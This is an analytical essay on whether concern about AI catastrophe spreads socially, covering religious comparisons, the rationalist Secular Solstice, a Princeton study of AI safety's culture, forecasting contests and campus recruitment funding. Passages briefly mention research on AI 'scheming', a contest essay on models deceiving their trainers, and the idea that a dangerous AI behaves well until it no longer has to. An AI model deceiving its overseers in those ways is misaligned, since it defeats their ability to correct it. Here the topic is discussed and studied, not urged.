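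By 2026 the label had become a more serious accusation. After an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bore moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Hughes had warned in 2008 that violence becomes likely when believers give particular scientists or firms a special role in the end of the world, and he recommended regulating whole fields of technology instead. Yudkowsky's appeal to law follows that advice, but a listener who is sure that one company is about to kill everyone may still resort to violence.

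### Everyone else's religion

Critics on the left, including Gebru and Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (First Monday, 2024), apply the comparison to a much larger group. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper traces these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that the same hope of a technological utopia motivates both the people racing to build general AI and many of those who warn about it.

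Torres has elsewhere described the bundle as a "new, secular religion" in which people build heaven themselves. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, replies in Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Torres treats separate beliefs as a single ideology. An effective altruist may well accept the argument about AI and reject transhumanism. The reply matters for the contagion charge because people who accept one belief and reject the rest are evidently choosing what to believe. Brennan allows that the concept helps outsiders follow a conversation whose premises they don't know.

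Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, also writes of an "AI cult", but her main example is Elon Musk. The cultists she describes expect to upload their minds and merge with superintelligent machines, and they want those machines built as fast as possible. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* compares Andreessen's own later manifesto for technological progress to the Nicene Creed. The manifesto contains the words "we believe" 113 times and a list of patron saints.

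Each camp has compared the other's beliefs to a religion. If resembling a religion discredits the fear that AI will kill everyone, it equally discredits the confidence that AI will save everyone, so the comparison doesn't help the reader decide which view is right.

### How well the features match

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, gives the most explicit list of features shared by millenarian stories and talk about AI. A millenarian story moves from a corrupted world through prophecy, tribulation and a threat to human survival to a rescue and finally a utopia. Thelot finds all six stages in talk about AI and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But Thelot takes the prophecy that AI will free people from their bodies from optimists and the threat to survival from pessimists, so few people may believe the whole story. Thelot also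 counts secular rescues, such as scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An accurate warning about a real asteroid would therefore match nearly as well.

The belief that the end is near fits only some people who worry about AI, since many think a catastrophe is decades away or may never happen. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that people who predict electronic immortality usually expect it within their own lifetimes. That looks like wishful thinking, which is a much less natural explanation when people predict that they will die young.

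Most millenarian movements promise that a faithful remnant will survive. In the catastrophe Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believers die with everyone else. Hughes found few religious movements that foretold an end with no redemption after it. Even Ragnarok, the Norse story in which the gods fall, leaves survivors and a new earth. Many people who fear AI hope for a wonderful future if AI goes well, but they don't think believing in the danger will earn them a place in it.

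The comparison is stronger on sacrifice, since the Giving What We Can pledge resembles a tithe and people have changed careers to work on AI risk. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists, who preach modesty and live in comfort, and cites a $10 million budget to promote one of MacAskill's books. Exploitative churches often have both generous followers and comfortable leaders. However, a church keeps the tithe, while people who take the pledge can give to malaria charities unrelated to AI.

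Of the parallels with apocalyptic religion, the figure of a prophet bears most directly on whether people copied the concern from one another. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) has chapters with titles such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Yudkowsky's essays did teach much of the community how to think, but he didn't originate the central idea. In the 1960s, the mathematician Jack Good had already described machines that improve themselves past human intelligence.

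Yudkowsky anticipated the accusation in posts from December 2007, where he argued that every cause, even a good one, drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He thought "is this a cult?" was a bad question because groups don't divide neatly into cults and non-cults, and he preferred to ask what a group was doing to resist the drift. This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that cultish behaviour refutes a cause. But it doesn't show that his own group resisted the drift, since a leader can describe a danger accurately and still fall into it.

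### A winter ritual in Berkeley

Ritual is the easiest feature to observe. On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music venue for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' midwinter holiday. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes a live band, a 28-person choir and chandeliers that dimmed as the songs and speeches grew more sombre. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and MIRI. At the darkest point the host, Raymond Arnold, sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights then gradually rose, and the evening ended with a song about people leaving Earth thousands of years from now.

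The holiday is easy to see as a religious service. Arnold invented it in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. He now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, the community's conference centre in Berkeley, and has described his role as that of a "village priest". *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes Lighthaven as "a modern day temple".

A critic could use that evening to make a serious case for contagion. A respected figure told a darkened room full of friends, some of whom work on AI, that they were probably going to die. Arnold recognised the danger, writing afterwards in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025) that the event has a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" and that organisers must not use it to shape people's beliefs. He says he wanted to help people face a possibility that frightened them, without persuading anyone that it was likely. Duncan reports that Arnold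 put the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Arnold expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to be as pessimistic as he was.

People's reactions give some evidence of how the evening affected them, which his intentions alone can't show. Those reactions varied, unlike those of the visitors in Cegłowski's story, who spoke in unison. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and helps direct the choir, told Religion News Service that she was "not as doomy as Ray" but found the danger plausible. Some people walked out halfway through. One commenter went home angry and sad and called the experience "Depression as a service". Another critic stayed away because the event seemed to reward people for being sad in public.

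The evidence of selection is better. Arnold wanted a speaker who had decided not to work on AI risk at all. A few people considered speaking but dropped out because the mood of the event didn't feel right to them. The audience therefore heard a narrower range of views than the community holds, though nobody had silenced anyone. A commenter on *General thoughts on Secular Solstice* describes another form of selection, calling the rejection of religious faith an "unofficial litmus test for full membership".

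Arnold sent out a feedback form, which asked mainly how the event had left people feeling. Asking the audience to estimate the chance of catastrophe before the show, just after it and a month later would have come much closer to measuring contagion. A lasting jump in the estimates would have been due to the singing rather than to any argument. It's also possible that the evening mostly comforted people who already believed. Amanda Luce, who attended, wrote that the service "was for the AI Doomers", and counted herself among them.

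### What a religious form is evidence of

Resemblance to apocalyptic religion is evidence against a warning only to the extent that false warnings show it more often than true ones. Suppose that nine in ten false warnings about the end of the world come with a prophet, a deadline and devoted followers, and that six in ten true ones do. Someone who starts at even odds and learns only that a warning has these features should lower their confidence in it from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the features can count against a warning without coming close to refuting it.

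True warnings can also share features with apocalyptic religion. Those about climate change have famous messengers, deadlines and calls for sacrifice. At the Solstice, the AI safety researcher Robert Miles read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living with the atomic bomb that replaced the bomb with AI. The substitution works because the two fears put people in the same emotional position, and the bombs were real. About four in ten American adults believe they are living in the end times, according to a Pew survey cited in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. Where that belief is so common, people will probably describe any large danger in apocalyptic language.

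A skeptic can answer that climate science has a record of predictions to check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections of global warming with observed temperatures and found that 10 matched. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes. This is a good objection, and better than the one about religion, but it concerns the quality of the evidence and would apply just as well if the people who worry about AI did nothing that resembled religious practice.

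The form of a belief is even weaker evidence of how it spreads. Two people can sing the same song at Solstice when one has spent years on the technical problem and the other came because her housemates did. Researchers could test a claim by the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who says in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* that rationalists and effective altruists built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem to spread, amplify and validate their ideology". They would need to examine the grants, courses and jobs rather than the rituals.

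### When the date passes

One possible test of whether fellowship sustains a belief is what believers do when a prophecy fails. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood was coming on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers inside the group. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no flood came, the believers kept their faith and began to seek converts. It became the standard proof that committed people respond to refutation by believing more strongly.

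In 2025 Thomas Kelly published an article, based on newly opened archives, that contradicts the account in *When Prophecy Fails*. Martin's group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date of the flood. After the flood failed to arrive, she recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped to bring about the events at the climax of the book. The case, therefore, no longer serves as the most famous example for anyone who predicts that people worried about AI will become more committed to their beliefs whatever happens.

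Other movements have survived failed predictions. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and then in October of that year. As Hughes notes, churches that grew out of this tradition still flourish. To explain such survival, Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 post that when a group suffers a shock, its doubters leave first, so the people who stay are more fervent on average even if nobody's faith has grown. By the same reasoning, if unconvinced readers leave LessWrong, the average reader becomes more worried about AI, and an outsider could easily mistake this for contagion.

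AI forecasters have made dated predictions that could prove wrong. By Hughes's account, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that self-willed artificial intelligence would emerge by 2023, with either apocalyptic or wonderful consequences, and 2023 passed without either. More recent forecasters have publicly revised their estimates, some to earlier dates and some to later ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put the median date for AI that would transform the world at about 2050; two years later she changed it to about 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Late that year he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and pushed his own estimate back to around 2030.

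Miller's followers also changed their date, so revision alone proves little. But they changed it only because it had passed. Cotra and Kokotajlo revised their dates years before those dates arrived, one to an earlier date and the other to a later one, as people do when they follow evidence. That is some sign that these two forecasters aren't repeating a doctrine, though it is much weaker evidence about readers who simply adopt the latest date.

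These dates, however, are for what AI will be able to do. Machines could reach every predicted ability on time and still harm nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for the catastrophe itself, so no passing date can refute them, and Andreessen's question about what would falsify the fear is strongest on this point. Part of the answer is that concern should fall if increasingly capable systems keep letting people correct them. Yudkowsky puts little weight on such evidence because he expects a dangerous system to behave well until it no longer has to. He may be right, but people who accept his argument give up one of the main kinds of evidence that could show they are wrong, and they should tell skeptics what other evidence would change their minds.

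## The Princeton study of how AI safety makes and spreads its ideas

In 2022 researchers at Princeton University began to study how the field of AI safety trains, pays and persuades people. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published the results in the journal First Monday in 2024, as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Later criticism, including Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) and Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety*, draws on the paper's description of the field.

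The team asked what social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the field together. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the habits its members use to decide what counts as knowledge. Both terms are neutral. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularised the second by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists.

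Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, and wondered what his money would do for a small, close-knit community. The abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists the four "sites" the team then analysed: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper describes practices but doesn't measure their effects. It also has no comparison group, because it mostly leaves out the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

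Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work would help explain what beliefs AI hype can make people "accept without really much critique". This is a claim about copying, and the evidence for it varies widely across the four sites.

### Forums and career advice

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student notices only later that one community has shaped most of these decisions. Ahmed says newcomers share a small canon, which also includes Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

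Most of this is ordinary training. Economics students also read the same few textbooks and apply for the jobs their teachers recommend. But people who learn from the same texts can also pick up the same mistakes from them.

Career advice mainly selects people for the field. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board sends people who accept the ranking into AI work. Ahmed objects that AI safety is no longer neglected, so part of the original case for joining no longer holds. Some insiders are uneasy too. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people has doubled their impact, on the grounds that if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research.

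The most direct evidence of copying at this site also comes from insiders. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns of newcomers who are confused but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". If that is common, outreach produces believers who haven't weighed the reasons, but the post gives no count of such newcomers.

Ahmed's own observations count against the contagion account. For years she has met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas, so plenty of contact hadn't led them to adopt the whole belief. She also says that many skeptics on the fringes of the community, whom contact alone hadn't persuaded, suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. She considers the release a marketing stunt, and it may have been, but someone alarmed by using a product is reacting to something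 besides their friends.

### Forecasting

Forecasters put probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI, and other people quote the numbers. People can repeat a number much more easily than the reasoning behind it, so forecasting is where an information cascade is most plausible. Ahmed adds that the field has its own polling organisations, which give journalists and policymakers figures on how many people fear AI will kill everyone.

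In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned half, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would settle the matter, but neither side persuaded the other to change its estimate much.

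People in a cascade should be easy to shift, so the fact that both groups ended up roughly where they began is some evidence that neither was in one. The evidence is weak, because the organisers had picked participants because they disagreed, and a person can be immovable without having good reasons. The result is also a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that more argument will show who has copied their views and who has thought them through, since these were careful people who exchanged reasons at length.

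### Research outside peer review

Much safety research appears first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Ahmed describes people posting unreviewed work and building on each other's posts very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, excluded these forums but acknowledged that they are central platforms for parts of the field.

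David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they gave him three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

Other reasons have little to do with ideology. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even fast conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers of every kind now post preprints before review, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing. Safety researchers have moved further from peer review than the rest of the field.

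Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the established venues. The Alignment Forum admits people only once existing members trust them, even if they work on alignment professionally, so newcomers are chosen by people who already share an outlook. Inside companies, selection can favour optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is part of the network the article criticises.

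Research fashions are another possible sign of copying. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts inside a model do) on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that money explains little of this popularity, since interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Prestige might still explain it, as might the fact that the research is interesting and a student can do it on a small model.

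More AI safety research is now peer reviewed. Silva examined 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But 94% of the 2,182 safety papers rely on automated metrics, so reviewers have mostly been checking measurements made on models. Their approval is little evidence that the wider argument for catastrophe is sound.

A paper can also pass review without anyone verifying its claims. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison. Still, missing replications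 are a much better reason to doubt a paper than the website where it first appeared.

### Prizes for persuading, and prizes for objecting

Some of the 2022 prize competitions could have come from any technical field, such as one for ideas for safety benchmarks and one for students who explained existing research clearly. Another offered $20,000 for short, effective arguments that AI safety matters, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. This practice best fits the critics' account, because the organisers wanted arguments that would persuade an audience, and an argument can be persuasive without being good. But it shows only what the organisers were trying to do, not how readers of the winning entries formed their views.

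In September 2022, however, the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its mind about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and promised $500,000 to anyone who moved that figure below 7% or above 35%. FTX collapsed less than two months later and the fund's staff resigned, so the contest never tested how willing they were to change their minds.

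Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than worried people thought. One of the two top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who looked at interest rates. People who expect AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Real interest rates were low, and the three concluded that financial markets didn't expect either outcome within decades. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument, based on human evolution, that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve much faster than its good behaviour. David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that, by default, a model is less than 1% likely to learn to deceive its trainers.

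A funder that wanted only agreement would have had no reason to pay for these essays or publicise them. It is harder to say how far the essays changed anyone's mind. The judges stressed that they didn't endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning entries, and they could admire an essay without revising their own estimates. The contest also reached mostly people who already read the forums. A sociologist who thought the whole framework was confused was unlikely to enter, and would have struggled to win because the rules asked for probabilities.

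### Two inward-looking fields

The Princeton team described the AI safety community as insular but did not compare it with another community. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* compared it with AI ethics by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers 68.2% of the time.

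Roytburg and Miller call this a schism and describe the bridges across it as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who have very many co-authors. Their evidence of distance is more convincing, though the gap is modest. Five steps through co-authors connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

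In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that in a collection of 3,555 papers, 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. They would like more joint work, but note that separation can preserve independent lines of inquiry. Separation also gives more weight to the points on which the two fields agree, such as the dangers of opaque models and weak governance.

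A closed community can still have well-founded beliefs. AI ethics is nearly as closed as AI safety, yet Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial face-analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women rests on measurements that other people can repeat, whoever the two of them write papers with. Similarly, the First Monday paper's description of AI safety isn't wrong just because the paper came out of a small, like-minded circle. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work.

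### How young sciences turn out

New fields often look like this. In the 1940s the physicist Max Delbrück gathered a small group of researchers to study viruses that infect bacteria. He persuaded them to work on the same few viruses, trained recruits at a summer course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and helped circulate unpublished results in a newsletter. The group helped found molecular biology. Within AI, *Strengthening Subcommunities* (Peng, Forde and colleagues, 2022) cites several subfields that have done well by running their own reviewing and publishing, and recommends that more subfields try it.

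Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago. They say the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of people who already believed that dangerous AI might be near and who may therefore read too much into odd behaviour. In the ape research, hopeful trainers saw sentences in the animals' signs. Herbert Terrace, who had led one of these projects, later reviewed the videotapes of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

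Delbrück's group and the ape trainers were probably about equally insular. But other laboratories could repeat the virus experiments and get the same results, while careful viewing of the tapes undermined the claim that the apes were making sentences. If the test is whether outsiders can confirm the results, Navaie's ten papers without an outside check are more worrying than the co-authorship map, and a published transcript of a model misbehaving is better evidence than a forum's opinion of it.

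Some insiders concede more than the Princeton team's evidence can establish. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum contributor aog finds views on human-level AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread through social networks and popular writing more than through independent reasoning. aog adds that this isn't unique to AI, since few people can build a useful worldview alone and new ones usually come from an intellectual scene. That seems historically right, but it doesn't help someone trying to count independent opinions.

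The correlation also has limits. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer, although many of the 17 still saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. If people in the field have copied anything wholesale, it is more likely that shared starting point than the conclusions they then argue about.

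## Recruitment of students on campus

The hypothetical student in the Princeton paper found AI safety through a campus group, as many people in the field have. In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News ran a Washington Post report on how these groups recruit, with Stanford as its main example.

In 2018, Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, helped develop a first-year class on preventing human extinction. He expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some worried more that AI would become as smart as people and destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy gave Edwards and his teaching partner, the epidemiologist Steve Luby, more than $1.5 million to launch an institute that supports student research on such risks and sponsors a student group.

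Luby seemed persuaded by the arguments about AI, and said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, though ChatGPT convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. They taught the same class and took money from the same funder, so neither fact can explain their different views.

### The funnel at Stanford

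Gabriel Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022) set out a plan for a Stanford AI alignment group that he was helping to start as an undergraduate. The group would advertise widely through email lists and short talks at the start of lectures, and offer free food and books at an introductory session. Students who signed up there would enter the "funnel", a reading group on a standard AI safety curriculum. Those who finished it, were still interested and seemed promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, invitation-only retreats and help finding a job in the field.

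The "funnel" Mukobi describes mostly sorts students rather than pushing them towards a conclusion. He expected many to drop out of the reading group, mainly because they would realise that they didn't want to work on AI safety, and he wrote that this "isn't a bad thing". His main measure of success was the number of students who went into alignment careers because of the group, which he wanted to balance with judgements of the students' skill and the group's reputation. This measure was less neutral, because it would not count a student who studied the argument carefully and found a flaw in it.

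The most damaging line in the Post's report is Mukobi's promise to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". It comes from a passage in the plan about the group's reputation among people who don't think alignment is worth working on. Mukobi meant to keep away from such professors until the group was better established, except to ask for a few minutes at the start of their classes, which is less sinister than the quotation sounds on its own. But it also meant that newcomers would discuss the argument without the people best placed to find a technical mistake in it, and people's agreement counts for more when they have heard good objections. In June 2023, Mukobi noted that the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans, but didn't say which.

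His own history only partly fits the contagion account. According to the Washington Post, he first heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity during a gap year in the pandemic, when he cared about animal welfare, and he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 the rapid progress of AI had made the warnings look prescient. Someone who responds to evidence would change his mind this way, but he had also spent the time in between among people who expected that progress and had told him what it would mean.

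Edwards was more troubled by where the students' reading came from. He noticed that authors on the community's forums revised their posts in response to comments, which worked as a kind of peer review. He liked how readable the posts were, but saw in them "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". This matters more for students than for researchers, who can usually tell which claims in a post an expert would dispute. By the time of the report, 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussions. A postdoctoral fellow was about to teach alignment in the computer science department, which Edwards welcomed as "a regular Stanford class".

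### What the fellowships paid

The Post reported that Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and money for their groups' expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half, and students on the fellowship led many of them.

Few of those students can have received $80,000. Open Philanthropy offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 for full-time work and paid part-time workers in proportion to their hours. Most of its grants went to people who worked 15 hours a week or less. Someone who worked 15 hours a week all year would have earned about $17,000 to $30,000, which is still a lot for running a student club, since most students do that unpaid.

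The fellowship also paid people to run groups on effective altruism, rationality and other subjects, so an organiser didn't have to be worried about AI to qualify. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on the programme at Open Philanthropy, said in August 2022 that they had heard of promising people taking other work because the pay was low. Zabel thought it worth raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour if that made a very strong group even five percentage points more likely. Bergal put open-mindedness and a concern for truth first among the qualities she wanted in an organiser, along with a good understanding of the group's subject. The programme had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly.

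Zabel wrote that "we're funding work, not feelings", but she preferred organisers who shared the foundation's goals, because organisers' work was hard to measure and those who shared the goals were less likely to leave for a better offer. She therefore worried about funding people who only pretended to share them. An applicant who understood this preference would have had a reason to sound more convinced than they were.

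### Two complaints from inside

The fullest account of such pressure is *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), in which a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism club explains why he resigned. Three months after he joined, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. He knew little about the ideas people were discussing, so he nodded along. After each conversation, he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he "couldn't help but be convinced".

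He describes this as a failure of his own reasoning, and it is close to copying other people's views. He had no time at the retreat to read the counterarguments, so he trusted the people around him. Afterwards, he found that people approved when he said he cared about AI safety, while anyone who gave it a lower priority had to explain why.

Other details in the post make it harder to blame the retreat alone. The conviction wore off after several months, when he reread some criticisms of the movement. He had become president soon after the retreat and stayed for a year, so his doubts apparently grew while he held a paid position. He calls the pay "outrageous" but says it didn't make him take the job more seriously. He also ran a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn, and says he convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously.

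His other main evidence comes from one introductory course, where he asked the five participants in the last week to name the world's most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in it, which he took as a sign that something had gone wrong. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. Commenters replied that two in five was weak evidence of groupthink, and that nobody expects students to study climate science before worrying about the climate. Their objections are fair, but his follow-up is better evidence than the students' answers. An organiser who pursues only the students with the approved answer will end up with a club that agrees on it, whether or not he has changed anyone's mind. He suspected this himself, writing that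 he probably overestimated how much organisers influence students and that the keenest members had mostly arrived with similar views.

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* is a 2022 forum post by someone whose university group had put them off. It criticises organisers who introduced effective altruism from prepared scripts and recorded details of private conversations in customer-tracking software without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. A friend of the writer at another university raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and then built on the claims he had disputed.

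The author worried mainly that people who point out flaws in arguments leave when nobody answers them, while people who want a purpose and a group of friends stay. The author illustrated this with two invented students, and a commenter replied that one could just as easily invent an independent-minded skeptic who joins and an aimless believer who leaves for another club. The author later came round to effective altruism after getting to know some older members who never tried to convert anyone, writing, "Eventually it rubbed off on me." This is social contagion in the plainest sense, though the author admired how those members reasoned, and the idea that spread was effective altruism in general rather than concern about AI.

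Both posts describe very few campuses. The Columbia president had first-hand experience of one and had talked to organisers at other selective American universities. *Bad Omens* draws on one university, a friend's experience at a second and conversations with an unstated number of organisers. In replies to the Columbia post, a student from another university reported an almost identical experience, but an organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of it. The Waterloo group ran no introductory courses, paid nobody and didn't try to turn students into effective altruists. These accounts establish that the practices existed, but give little idea of how common they were.

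The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed with much of the complaint. She said her team tested organisers by putting counterarguments to them, and that one of the most common reasons for turning a group down was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them. Her account is evidence that the centre was trying to filter out people who had copied their views, and that its staff often met such people among those who wanted to run groups. She rejected the charge that retreats work mainly by weakening people's defences, and said they give people time to think about how to change their lives.

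A former worker at CFAR's rationality workshops was more alarmed. Those workshops had deliberately used the same intense atmosphere to make people receptive to new ways of thinking but, in this person's experience, never to promote a conclusion about AI. Another respondent, who was very worried about AI, had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk. This person feared they would think very differently if they had ended up in another social environment, which is the worry G. A. Cohen had about Oxford and Harvard.

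### After the stipends

In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that from the end of the year it would stop paying undergraduates who ran AI safety groups part-time, though it would still cover their groups' expenses. It handed the funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which said it was considering whether to pay organisers at all.

Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced in July 2025 that Kairos, a small nonprofit, would take over support of the AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy and fund them at similar levels. Open Philanthropy had already given Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 to advise and train such groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. A new group now gets $500 at first, then a budget that its leaders draw up with a mentor. Only some graduate students can receive a personal stipend.

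The stipends don't seem to have been what kept students interested. If they had been, many groups should have folded when the payments stopped. But in autumn 2025 Kairos was supporting 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, compared with the 20 or so campuses the Post had counted two years earlier. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since Kairos counts universities in its own programme. Public interest in AI had also grown, and organisers could still hope for a well-paid job later.

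Funding has shifted toward later stages of recruitment into the field. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, when the foundation spent over $400 million on AI safety according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Many post-university research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026.

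### The next generation at Penn

34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student journalist's account, describes recruitment at the University of Pennsylvania by April 2026. It follows Hazem Hassan, a first-year student who revived the university's effective altruism club. Nobody on campus recruited him. He had discovered the movement at school and arrived hoping to join a club, but found its online chat empty. The earlier organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety".

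Hassan changed his plans in large part because of a 2025 paper by the Penn psychologist Philip Tetlock, which reported that even skeptical superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, saw a 7.6% chance of disaster from AI by 2100. Hassan compared this to a game in which two people each pick a number from one to 13 and, if they match, "I kill half of everybody." But the forecasters' question also counted as a disaster a future in which most people survived and average happiness around the world fell below four out of ten. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Hassan had good reason to defer to forecasters, but he took their estimate to mean something simpler and more frightening than it did.

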